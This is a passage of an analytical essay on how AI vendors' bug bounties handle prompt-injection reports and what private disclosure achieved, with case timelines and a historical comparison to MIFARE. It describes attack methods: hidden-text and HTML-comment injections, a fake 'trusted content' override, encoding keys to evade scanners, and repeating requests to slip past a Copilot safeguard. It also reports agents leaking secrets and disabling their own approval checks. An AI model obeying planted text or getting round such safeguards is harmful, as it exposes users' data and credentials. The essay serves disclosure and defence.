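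When one company makes the model and another makes the application, it may also be unclear which should receive the report. About 48% of the model providers in the study addressed AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of the other vendors. Piao and colleagues want application makers to forward reports to the model's maker or state openly whose model they use.

Piao and colleagues say that Asana, which makes project-management software, accepted prompt-injection reports in 2020, giving March in one place and June in another. Both dates look doubtful because they fall about two years before anyone reported the attack to OpenAI. The error, if it is one, doesn't affect the study's counts of current policies, which run to August 2025. Some of those policies have changed since, most notably OpenAI's.

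### What four vendors ask for

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems is the clearest scale. It grades a prompt injection by what the attacker can do to somebody else. An attack that steals another user's data, or takes a privileged action on that user's behalf, is Critical if it requires no action from the victim and Important if the victim has to click. Staff also consider how easy the attack is. On this scale, EchoLeak would be Critical because it needed no click, and Rehberger's earlier attack on Copilot would be Important because it needed one.

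Attacks that only influence the assistant's output have a separate entry in the classification. The planted email that leads Copilot to give an employee a thief's bank details would seem to belong there, since no data leaves the company and Copilot itself takes no privileged action. The loss could still be larger than from many leaks. Microsoft also does not count getting an assistant to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, as a vulnerability, whatever method the researcher used.

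Accounts of Google's rules conflict. In October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the new programme excluded prompt injections. But *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo of Google, describes the same programme as covering data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection.

The two accounts can be reconciled. SecurityWeek's list of what Google accepts includes attacks that change a victim's account or data and attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and an injection can do either. Google apparently pays nothing for a report that only shows a model followed planted text, but it pays up to $20,000 if the text changed someone's account in a leading product such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 if it leaked sensitive data. In *How we're securing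 the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) instead direct complaints about a model's output to the feedback function inside each product, which records the model version and the context that Google's safety teams need.

The rules this programme replaced were more explicit. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an injection counted if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. It also counted if it reached a tool whose answers fed into decisions directly affecting users. This second criterion would have covered an attacker who stops an AI log reader from raising an alarm, even though nothing leaks and no account changes. SecurityWeek lists no equivalent in the new programme. Google also used to set rewards using a grid of impact and probability, so an attack that worked less often could still qualify for a smaller reward.

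OpenAI has changed its policy the most. When Piao and colleagues read the policy, OpenAI excluded model flaws from its bounty because they were not separate bugs that it could fix directly, but it offered an unpaid route for reporting them. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that names third-party prompt injection as a category. A report qualifies if the attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time, a numerical threshold that is rare in these policies.

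ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* quotes a further condition from the programme's rules. A finding must have a clear set of steps that would address it, because OpenAI wants to pay for bug fixes and not for "general product improvements". For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI also asks for a direct path to user harm and "discrete remediation steps". OpenAI's staff can move a report between this programme and the older one for ordinary security bugs.

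Anthropic's rules are the hardest of the four to apply. The bounty policy it published on HackerOne on 7 May 2026 does not mention prompt injection. Anthropic asks for reproducible steps and a working demonstration of a flaw in its infrastructure or code, and it excludes issues with "model content and responses", which researchers can send to a separate address. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes adversarial testing of its models. Researchers can apply to join a separate bounty for model safety, but Anthropic redirects technical vulnerabilities reported there to the ordinary channel. A prompt injection that leaks data involves both a model's response and the code that acts on it, so a researcher could argue that it is either a content issue or a code flaw.

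The bounty policy gives some hints about where the border lies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer for permission before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass this check. An injection that gets a command past the check should therefore qualify as a flaw in the code. Developers can also turn on a mode that lets Claude Code edit files in the working folder without asking. If other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers that the developer's responsibility.

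### One report under four sets of rules

In a hypothetical report, a stranger emails the office worker, and the next time she asks her assistant about her week, it sends her calendar to the stranger's server without her clicking anything. The researcher tested the email on their own accounts, and it worked in 30% of attempts. The table gives one interpretation of how each vendor's published rules would apply if the assistant were its product, though the vendor's staff could decide otherwise.

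| Vendor | In the report's favour | Against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Another person's data leaks without a click | Staff may consider the attack harder to carry out | Accepted, probably as Critical |
| Google, as described by SecurityWeek | Sensitive data leaves without the user's approval | Staff may have trouble reproducing it | Accepted, for up to $15,000 |
| OpenAI | A stranger's text makes an agent leak private information | 30% is below the 50% minimum | Refused as it stands |
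| Anthropic | Others can repeat the steps, and data leaks | Staff may treat it as an issue with model responses | Unclear |

The same email could therefore be a critical vulnerability at one company and ineligible for a reward at another, even though the woman loses her calendar in both cases.

Vendors have good reason to want reports they can reproduce. In Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the staff who check prompt-injection reports explain why reproducing an attack is difficult. Models in the same family answer differently, a product's settings change over time, and even identical requests can produce different answers. If an attack fails when the staff try it, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

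The number of tries a vendor needs to reproduce an attack depends heavily on how often the attack works. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7^5) and about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten tries are usually enough to see it work. An attack that works 1% of the time takes about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

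A vendor also needs repeatable attacks to check its own repair. Suppose an attack worked half the time before the change and fails ten times in a row afterwards. Luck alone would produce that about once in a thousand cases, so the change probably did something. If the attack had worked only 1% of the time, ten failures would mean nothing, because they would be the normal result without any repair. If it had worked 30% of the time, luck alone would produce 13 failures in a row only about 1% of the time, so a 50% threshold is stricter than a vendor needs for checking a repair.

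An attack can also easily cross the 50% threshold by chance. One with a true success rate of 30% will work at least five times in ten trials about 15% of the time, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many trials a researcher should run. A researcher could therefore repeat the ten trials until at least five succeeded. Someone who honestly reported a 30% success rate from a thousand trials would be less likely to be paid, despite having much better evidence.

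The threshold is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try more than once. Three of these emails to the same person would succeed about 66% of the time, if the attempts are independent. It is unclear from the announcement whether a report that described all three emails as a single attack would pass OpenAI's test. Google's old grid handled this better, because a middling probability lowered the reward but did not affect whether the flaw counted.

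### Three disputed refusals

Google, Microsoft and GitHub have each turned down a report that its finder considered a real vulnerability, and each gave a different reason.

In October 2025, Google declined to fix a prompt injection in its Gemini assistant that the security company FireTail had reported. Google classed it as social engineering, not a security bug. The attack uses Unicode characters that do not appear on the screen but still reach the model, so an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking message.

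Social engineering normally means deceiving a person into doing what the attacker wants. Vendors have long excluded it from bounties, partly to stop researchers from phishing their staff, and both of Anthropic's policies also exclude it. The exclusion arguably applies to Gemini when hidden text only makes the assistant give a false summary, because nothing happens until the user believes the summary and acts on it, as with any scam. Google can't promise that every answer is true, and if it accepted a false summary as a security bug, it would have to accept a great many other misleading answers too.

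But the user in this case has little chance to be careful, because the deception works on the model and she sees a clean message. Google also accepts some deception as a security problem. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI programme covers phishing through code planted on Google-branded sites, if the result is convincing and carries no warning that a user wrote it. Instructions that make Gemini repeat an attacker's claim in its own answer have much the same effect, since the user sees the claim under Google's name. The remedy is also unusually concrete, because ordinary code can strip most invisible characters before the model receives them, though some languages and emoji need a few of them. This wouldn't solve prompt injection, but the model and the user would at least be reading the same text.

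In January 2026, Microsoft was in a dispute with John Russell, a security engineer who had reported four problems in Copilot. According to HackingPassion, these included leaking the system prompt through prompt injection, bypassing file upload limits by encoding the file as text, and running commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, this raised the question of whether Russell had found real threats or known limitations of language models.

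Microsoft was applying its published rule on system prompts. A developer who puts a password in the system prompt has made a mistake that no model can make safe, and treating every leaked prompt as a vulnerability would reward researchers for finding text that should never have been secret. The sandbox case is less clear. Running commands there is harmless if the sandbox holds nothing that belongs to anyone else and the commands can't reach outside it, which is presumably why Microsoft saw no vulnerability. Russell argues that the commands should not have run at all and that an attacker could later combine such weaknesses with another flaw, but under Microsoft's rules a weakness that is only part of an attack does not count.

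Microsoft's handling of Reprompt, another Copilot flaw from that month, shows that it considers whether an attack has a victim other than the person running the test. Microsoft saw no such victim in Russell's findings. Reprompt, also described by HackingPassion, began with a single click on a link. Copilot then took a series of further commands from the attacker's server and could expose the user's recent files, location and conversation history, even after the user closed the window. Microsoft patched it about a week after Russell's reports became public.

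When Tenable reported a prompt injection affecting GitHub's coding assistant, GitHub replied that Workspace Trust already covers the case, which put the burden on the user. Workspace Trust is a feature of the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer opens a folder, the editor asks whether she trusts its authors, and it restricts what can run until she agrees. GitHub's position has some logic, because code from a stranger was dangerous long before AI assistants, and anyone who marks a malicious project as trusted may run the attacker's program even if no language model is involved.

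The trust prompt predates the assistant. A developer who clicks "trust" may only mean that she is willing to open and build the project, and she has no reason to think that a sentence in a text file could now direct an agent with access to her other tools. She also can't do much work until she clicks it. Even a project she rightly trusts may contain text from outsiders, such as a contributed document or a component written by someone else. Her click is therefore weak evidence that she accepted these risks.

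### Duplicates, missing remedies and the user's responsibility

Vendors also reject reports on a few general grounds, the most practical of which is duplication. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This is sensible for ordinary software, where one repair in the shared code fixes them all. With prompt injection, it can lead to the problem Thacker complained of, because a triager who treats the model's susceptibility to injection as the underlying cause could close every later report as a duplicate of the first.

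Google made a related argument in its 2024 post that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks and that staff can't easily decide which ones are the same. The argument also applies to rewordings of an injection, but much less to the routes by which data leaves, because a vendor can count those and close them one at a time.

Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways to bypass its permission dialog, and it warns researchers that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. This is fair as a decision about payment, but it is no reassurance to users, because a duplicate report means that someone else has found a flaw that is still open.

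The requirement that a report have a discrete remedy is harder to defend. OpenAI's reason is understandable, because its staff already work on making the model more robust and an outsider who suggests it adds nothing. A bounty programme works best when an engineer can take a report, change something and close the ticket. But this rule makes a report's validity depend partly on whether the vendor can fix the flaw. EchoLeak's route through Microsoft Teams would easily qualify, while the rule might exclude the finding that an email worded for a human reader gets past the injection filter, which will probably matter for longer.

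A bounty program need not reward every useful report, so a bounty decision shouldn't be treated as a verdict on safety. When a vendor calls a report "out of scope", outsiders can't tell whether the vendor found no risk, already knew about the risk, left it to another department, or didn't know what to do about it.

Responsibility can reasonably pass to the user when she has made a real choice. Someone who turns on automatic edits in Claude Code has switched off a safeguard, presumably after seeing a description of what the mode does. The office worker has made no comparable choice, because her employer connected the assistant, she can't stop strangers from emailing her, and the product is meant to summarise those emails. The argument that the user is responsible is also stronger if the vendor has explained the danger plainly where she makes the choice. A triager could check this before closing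 a report for that reason.

### After the vendor closes a report

In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make some change. The rate was similar across Google's other bounties, so it doesn't suggest that the company is more suspicious of AI reports. Many of the reports that led to no change were surely mistaken or about jailbreaks. But a few may have described real injections that Google chose not to act on, and it is unclear what happened to the people exposed to them.

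When a vendor closes a prompt-injection report, it normally issues no advisory or CVE, so an employer that relies on those notices never hears of the attack. The vendor has decided to leave a known weakness in place and has told only the person who reported it. This is the main objection to how vendors handle such reports, and it applies even when they were right to refuse payment.

Vendors have a good reason not to publish every report. A notice for each rewording of the same trick would bury the few that call for action, and most users could do nothing with a notice that a certain phrase works 30% of the time. But this doesn't justify failing to tell users that strangers' emails can direct the assistant, or that a particular setting exposes a calendar.

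A researcher whose report is refused may still publish, and the disputes over Gemini and Copilot did become public, but some of the rules on this are unclear. Google pays rewards only if researchers give it time to fix the problem, but says that it does not buy silence. Project Zero's practice was to end the embargo if a vendor refused to fix a bug. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation before revealing a vulnerability to anyone. Its policy does not separately cover reports it has closed as out of scope, beyond a reference to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, so a cautious researcher could stay silent about something that the vendor has no plans to change.

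Anthropic's policy also allows an outcome between fixing the problem and rejecting the report. If a report leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation, it may, at its discretion, pay the researcher $100. The sum is small, and users may never read the documentation, but the policy lets a triager decide that users should be told about a risk even though the product won't change.

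## What did private notification and waiting achieve in the recorded cases?

Researchers who publish a prompt injection often report when they told the vendor, when the vendor changed something and when they went public. These timelines are fairly good evidence of what vendors did after being notified, but weaker evidence of whether delaying publication protected anyone, because nobody can rerun the same case with immediate publication.

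### The first report

On 3 May 2022 Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported prompt injection to OpenAI. He had found it while sorting texts into categories with GPT-3, the model OpenAI then sold to developers. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives no further dates until 22 September, when the company made the report public, 142 days after the first email.

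Preamble does not mention any change by OpenAI in those 142 days or any agreed deadline. OpenAI may have used the examples to train a later model without telling Preamble, but outsiders cannot see any improvement.

Preamble recalls in *5 Years of Defending AI* that its remedy was to have models treat "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens differently, so that a developer's commands would count as instructions and a stranger's text would not. Language models still lack that boundary. The 142-day embargo was much too short to build it, and even four years would not have been enough.

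Cefalu's report stayed private until Riley Goodside demonstrated the attack on Twitter in September 2022, according to Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022). Neither Selvi nor Preamble suggests that Goodside knew of the report. By 15 September, day 135, Twitter users were making a GPT-3 bot run by a company called Remoteli.io post whatever they liked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*. Cefalu published about a week after they started. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), he explained that he did so because the attack had been in the news all month and people were now using it.

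The silence probably did little damage. Preamble itself says that prompt injection posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, because the models were so limited and had no connection to outside systems. A hijacked Twitter bot could embarrass its owner, but it had no access to private email that it could leak. For the same reason, the silence protected very little, and it kept the news from the developers who could have used it most, those deciding what to build on GPT-3. Remoteli.io, for example, could have decided not to let its bot answer strangers unsupervised if it had known that they could hijack it.

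### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger published nearly one post a day on his blog, Embrace the Red, about agents he had hijacked with planted text. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Twenty-seven concern 15 named products, mostly coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. The other two are a general piece on research agents and a demonstration of an "AI virus".

According to *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the page that introduced Rehberger's series, vendors had fixed many of the flaws, and he was publishing others to pressure vendors who did not respond. He did not say how many had been fixed. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", reviewed the first 15 posts in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) and wrote that in an "alarming number of cases" a vendor had let 90 or 120 days pass without a fix.

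The titles of the posts give a rough idea of the numbers. Three posts about the coding agent Amp say that the flaw is fixed. Three more, about Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, carry CVE numbers, which suggests that someone treated the flaw as an ordinary bug to repair. That leaves 21 posts with no sign of a repair in the title. The number of open flaws was probably well below 21, because a title need not mention a fix. One of the 21, for instance, concerns a simple programming mistake in how an Anthropic file tool checked folder names, which is easy to correct. (Another researcher, Elad Beber, had reported the same mistake independently, so here too the secret had more than one owner.)

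When the 90- or 120-day deadline passed without a fix, Rehberger published so that users could "take steps to protect themselves and make informed risk decisions". Users of those products could therefore start protecting themselves only after he published.

Willison suggests that the vendors mostly left alone the flaws they couldn't fix without badly damaging the product. He calls some of the systems "insecure as designed".

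Some of the cases fit this well. Devin, an agent that works on programming tasks by itself, ran whatever commands a planted text gave it. Jules, Google's equivalent, had unrestricted access to the internet. A programming agent has to run commands and download components, so removing these abilities would leave the vendor with little to sell. The cases where a repair barely affected users fit too. Amp and GitHub Copilot could edit their own settings files, and planted text could use this to switch off requests for the user's approval. Users lose almost nothing when an agent can't rewrite its own permissions. Claude Code ran a few network commands without asking because they only look up an address, but an attacker who controls the server that answers the lookup can read stolen data out of the address. If those commands require approval, a developer only has to click occasionally. The posts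 on all three products include either the word "fixed" or a CVE number.

Other cases fit badly. Both Amp and Jules could leak data by loading an image, and both followed instructions written in invisible characters. The titles of the Amp posts report both flaws as fixed, while the titles of the Jules posts and Willison's summaries of them mention no repair. A coding agent hardly needs to load images from untrusted servers or follow invisible instructions, and Amp's repairs suggest that a vendor can remove both behaviors. Two months later, Google declined FireTail's report about invisible text in Gemini because it considered the attack social engineering, not because it argued that a repair would make Gemini less useful.

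Rehberger's explanation, in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), is that some vendors seem unsure how to deal with prompt injection and meanwhile keep adding riskier features. That would explain why the image flaws stayed open, since even a flaw that is easy to fix can stay open if nobody at the company thinks it is their job. Willison's explanation holds for the flaws involving commands and internet access, where a vendor has to choose between safety and a working product.

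### One attack on three coding agents

*Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes how three large companies received reports of nearly the same attack and each handled it differently. This is closer to an experiment than the Month of AI Bugs, in which each vendor mostly had its own flaw. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the first case himself and then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the others.

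The attack takes place on GitHub, the website where developers keep and discuss their code. An outsider can propose a change to a project (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). GitHub Actions, an automation service, can run a program each time someone does either. Many projects use it to start an AI agent that reviews the change or sorts the issue. The agent reads the outsider's text on a machine that also holds the project's secret keys, such as the key that charges model use to the project's account. Guan made the agents leak these keys through GitHub itself, so he didn't need his own server.

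Anthropic's **Claude Code Security Review** checks proposed code changes (pull requests) for security problems. It copied the pull request's title directly into its prompt and did not limit the commands Claude could run. Guan wrote a title telling Claude to list the machine's running programs and their settings, which included the keys. Claude did so and posted the keys under the pull request as a "security finding". They also appeared in the automation log, where an attacker could collect them with less chance of the maintainers noticing.

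Guan reported this on 17 October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. After learning that it could, the company raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It paid Guan $100 on 25 November. The exact days here come from Black & White Path's summary, *Prompt Injection Threat*, and the months for Anthropic agree with other press accounts.

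Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked *ps*, the command Guan had used to list the programs, and added security advice to the documentation. Guan points out that Claude could get the same keys by reading the files from which *ps* takes its information. The block therefore stopped his demonstration but not the attack. The advice may have been more useful, because a maintainer who read it could keep the tool away from strangers' pull requests. The payment happens to match the $100 that Anthropic's later policy offers for reports that lead to a warning in the documentation.

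**Gemini CLI Action**, from Google, answers and sorts issues. It added each issue's title, text and comments to the end of its prompt. The researchers wrote a comment with a fake "trusted content" section, which overrode Gemini's safety instructions, and Gemini posted its own key publicly. They reported this on 29 October 2025, and Google paid them $1,337 on 20 January 2026. Guan does not mention what Google changed. The only date for a fix comes from a blog post, VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, which reports that Google resolved the problem between October and November 2025 but gives no details. The payment is the only clear public sign that Google took the report seriously.

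**GitHub Copilot Agent**, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, takes an issue and writes the code to resolve it. The attacker's issue looked harmless but contained instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides from human readers but Copilot still reads. For the attack to work, a maintainer then had to assign the issue to Copilot.

GitHub had built three barriers around the agent, and Guan got past each of them:

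- A filter removed the keys from the environment in which Copilot ran its commands. The programs running beside it still had them, and *ps* could list those programs too.
- A scanner searched Copilot's work for text that looked like a key. Guan had Copilot encode the keys first, and the scanner did not recognise them.
- A firewall blocked unapproved websites, but GitHub itself was approved. Copilot simply saved the encoded keys to the project as part of its proposed code.

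Guan reported this on 8 February 2026. GitHub closed the report, replying that the issue was known and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan then took apart Copilot's published program and found the filter, with its list of the keys it was supposed to hide. Because the product contained code written to prevent the leak, it was hard to call the leak harmless. GitHub reopened the report, and on 4 March it paid him $500.

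Black & White Path records a fix on that date, but in the reply Guan quotes, GitHub calls the leak a known "architectural limitation" and says it is still exploring ways to restrict it. GitHub's own wording is better evidence than a summary, so it is safer to conclude that Guan's persistence got the report accepted but did not get the leak fixed.

By the time Guan published on 15 April 2026, Anthropic had received 180 days' notice, Google 168 and GitHub 66. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three had issued an advisory.

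Anthropic made its last recorded change 141 days before publication. Publishing in November would have given attackers a recipe that also worked against Google's agent and, as it turned out, GitHub's, which is a defensible reason for the extra wait. But the recipe still partly worked against Anthropic's tool, and waiting delayed a warning that project maintainers could have acted on at any time. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change from a copy of the project, so the projects most at risk from pull requests were those that had changed this setting. Their maintainers could have changed it back. They could also have given the agent a short list of permitted tools, which Guan recommends to everyone running such an agent.

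The embargo also left out every other maker of this kind of agent. Guan believes the attack works wherever an agent reads strangers' text on a machine that holds secrets, and his examples include email agents, bots in the workplace chat service Slack and tools that deploy software automatically. He could write privately to three companies but not to every company that had made the same design choice, and most of the others presumably learned of the attack from the news.

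### Two Copilot links

The office worker's case began with an email, but an attack can also begin with a link. Varonis, a data security company, found two attacks on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that began when the user clicked a link to a real Microsoft address. The address contained a prompt written by the attacker.

In the first attack, Reprompt, Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page opened. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from web addresses before fetching them, but Varonis found in *Reprompt* (2026) that it worked only on the first request. In a test with a secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second, so an attacker only had to ask Copilot to do everything twice. According to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, 135 days later.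 Varonis published once Microsoft had confirmed the patch.

The second attack, CoSnitch, used the same kind of link, but the link only filled in the prompt, and the user still had to press Enter. An attacker could avoid this by adding a second, undocumented setting that made Copilot run the prompt immediately. Copilot could then search a connected Gmail account and put what it found into a web address. In one test it retrieved a password from an email. Varonis's *CoSnitch* (2026) also describes a web page with hidden instructions. When asked to summarize the page, Copilot saved the instructions to its permanent memory of the user.

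Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026, between 230 and 260 days later. Microsoft already had the report when it patched Reprompt, a closely related attack, in January 2026, so CoSnitch cannot have been a way around that patch. The CoSnitch patches took another seven months. Varonis does not explain the delay or say what the patches changed.

It is unclear whether eight months of secrecy protected Copilot's users. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the attack, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did. By Varonis's own account, the theft looked like Copilot's normal traffic and the change to memory left no trace that security software would detect. Microsoft could have searched its own logs, but Varonis does not mention any such search.

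Secrecy also offered little protection, because anyone with patience could have found the flaw during those eight months the same way Varonis did. Its researchers asked Copilot how to make a prompt run by itself, and Copilot refused and gave reasons. They asked about the reasons, and after several rounds Copilot named the undocumented setting while incorrectly explaining that it no longer worked.

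Before the patch, users could have disconnected Gmail or checked what Copilot had stored in its memory. Varonis did not advise users to connect fewer services until the day of the patch, when the advice was least urgent. It could have said the same in December without mentioning the link. Memory is a particular worry because a planted instruction stays there until the user deletes it. A patch that blocks new instructions would not by itself remove old ones, and Varonis does not mention whether Microsoft cleared them.

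### The timelines side by side

The table adds EchoLeak and ZombieAgent to these cases. Where a source gives only a month, the number of days is a range.

| Case | Reported | Changed by vendor | Published | Days from report to publication | Link of the attack that the vendor closed | Related attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Preamble) | 3 May 2022 | No change recorded | 22 Sept 2022 | 142 | None | Every later prompt injection |
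| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 131–161 | Data leaving through images and links | SearchLeak, a different route in the same product, by June 2026 |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | 31 Aug 2025 | 13 Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 135 or slightly more | Not stated | CoSnitch, reported before this patch |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | 26 Sept 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026 | 104 | Opening links taken from emails | Itself a successor to ShadowLeak |
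| Claude Code Security Review | 17 Oct 2025 | By 25 Nov 2025 | 15 Apr 2026 | 180 | One command; advice added to the documentation | Another command reads the same keys |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 Oct 2025 | Reportedly by Nov 2025 | 15 Apr 2026 | 168 | Not stated | The same pattern in the other two agents |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Dec 2025 | 18 Aug 2026 | 18 Aug 2026 | 230–260 | Not stated | Close to Reprompt |
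| GitHub Copilot Agent | 8 Feb 2026 | No repair confirmed | 15 Apr 2026 | 66 | None confirmed | The same pattern in the other two agents |

Private notice worked best for the four attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT as assistants. In each case, the vendor stopped the reported attack on its own servers, and the researchers published the details on the day of the fix or later, so the publication did not give attackers a working method. Users benefited without having to do anything.

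Private notification and waiting achieved less for the coding agents. A project's maintainers choose which events start the agent, which tools it may use and which keys it can access, so much of the exposure depends on settings that the vendor doesn't control. Anthropic's new documentation was rightly addressed to maintainers, but one who had installed the tool in September had no particular reason to read the instructions again in November.

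A repair can also be weaker than it looks from outside. In a case described by the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for building agents, to make an agent that leaked its data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and shipped a fix within two months, faster than most of the repairs in the table. When the researchers tested the fix, it seemed to consist mainly of a filter that recognised their particular text. The security blog mbgsec argues that such a repair creates "an illusion of security", since another wording will soon get through. That criticism is fair for the filter and for Anthropic's block on *ps*, but less so for the repair of EchoLeak, where Microsoft closed a route by which data could leave the product, whatever the wording of the attack.

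The length of the wait had little to do with the quality of the result. OpenAI restricted ZombieAgent's links in 81 days, and Anthropic took at most 39 days to block one command. Preamble waited 142 days with no visible change, and Varonis waited at least 230 days for patches it doesn't describe. The result seems to depend more on whether the report identified a particular piece of software that an engineer could change. Preamble's report did not, because in 2022 the model had hardly any product around it to change.

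The benefit of waiting is harder to establish than the benefit of private notification. If Aim Labs had published its EchoLeak report immediately, Microsoft would have had the same information and might well have worked faster. But attackers would also have had a working attack on every company using Copilot, months before the repair, which is a strong argument for waiting in this case. Devin and GitHub's agent had still not been repaired when the wait ended, so waiting only postponed the same danger. Whether the delay helped is unclear, because neither Rehberger nor Guan gives figures for attacks on these products before and after publication.

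### The reports nobody published

These cases are not a representative sample of prompt-injection reports, because a timeline becomes public only if the researcher writes it up, and many never do. Some researchers lose interest when the vendor closes the report, and others may have agreed to stay silent. Including their reports would probably add to the cases in which notification achieved nothing visible. Quick repairs are probably missing too, since researchers may not think a small problem fixed within a week is worth writing up.

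Vendors made or reportedly made some change in six of the eight cases in the table, compared with about one in six reports in the first year of Google's AI bounties. The figures are not directly comparable, because Google's covers every kind of AI report, but anyone who took the table as typical would expect far too much from sending a report.

Commercial incentives also affect the selection. Radware, Aim Security, Preamble and Varonis all sell security products, and they account for five of the eight rows. Varonis ends its account of CoSnitch by offering readers a demonstration and a free assessment of their data. Such a company has good reason to choose an attack on a famous assistant, give it a memorable name and stress that the customer's existing software would have missed it. It has less reason to write about a flaw in an obscure product, or one that users can avoid by changing a free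 setting.

This doesn't make the dates wrong, since a vendor could easily contradict an invented timeline. But it favours attacks on Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants, which run on the vendor's own servers and which the vendor can repair without the customer's help. Private notice works best under those conditions. The table includes coding agents because of Guan and his colleagues, but it includes no company that runs its own small agent on somebody else's model.

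## How were earlier flaws disclosed when they could not be patched?

Researchers had to disclose flaws that had no patch long before prompt injection, usually because the flaw was in a chip that people already owned. They handled four such cases, from 2008 to 2019, in three ways. In the MIFARE Classic and Spectre cases, the technical details stayed secret for about seven months. The BadUSB researchers announced the flaw but withheld their code, and the researcher who found checkm8 published everything at once.

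### MIFARE Classic: an early warning and a late recipe

In 2008, about 200 million contactless cards contained the MIFARE Classic, a chip from the Dutch company NXP. People used them to pay fares in London and the Netherlands and to open office doors. When someone holds such a card to a reader, the card and reader each prove that they know a secret key. They do this with CRYPTO1, an encryption method that NXP kept secret. NXP built it into the chip's circuits, so nobody could change it on a card already in use.

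In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (2008), Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues at Radboud University in Nijmegen describe how they broke the security of the MIFARE Classic smart card. With a device that costs about €40, an attacker can pose as a card, try to log in to a genuine reader once or twice, and compute the key in under a second. By listening to a real card and reader, the attacker can recover all the keys they use and clone the card. Reprogramming the readers to break off after a failed login doesn't stop the attack.

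NXP already knew the chip had a security problem. At a hacker congress in Berlin in December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz had announced that they had reconstructed the chip's CRYPTO1 algorithm by taking the chip apart layer by layer. They did not publish the algorithm or show a practical way to obtain keys. According to NXP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company learned of the problem on 31 December and immediately set up a task force.

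On Friday 7 March 2008, the Radboud group had a working attack. Radboud University Nijmegen's press statement, *Ontmanteling contactloze chipkaart* (2008), records whom the group told and when. It told the government the same day because state security might be at risk. On Saturday, staff from the Dutch intelligence service came to Nijmegen and confirmed that the attack worked. The group warned NXP on Sunday and Trans Link Systems, the company behind the Dutch transit card, on Monday. On Wednesday, a minister informed parliament and the university issued its statement.

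Radboud's statement named the chip and explained that a thief could clone an employee's card by bumping into the employee with a portable reader. It advised building owners to strengthen their other checks. It left out the cryptographic details, which the group promised to publish much later, in consultation with the parties directly involved. Radboud knew of no technical countermeasure at the time, though NXP thought some could reduce the risk considerably.

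The embargo therefore covered only the attack method, while the danger itself was public. Building owners received a warning three days after NXP did, but the full paper came out on 6 October, 211 days after NXP was notified. The attack improved in the meantime. In March it still needed several hours of recorded login attempts and a very large table of precomputed values.

### NXP goes to court

Radboud sent NXP the finished paper in confidence in June, and in July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication. An NXP vice president later said in a BBC interview that the company wanted only a delay, to give customers time to protect themselves (quoted in Kobie, *Oyster card hack is published*). But according to the Dutch computing magazine Computable, NXP had declined Radboud's offer to let an arbitrator set the publication date. It's hard to see why NXP would refuse that offer if it only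 wanted more time.

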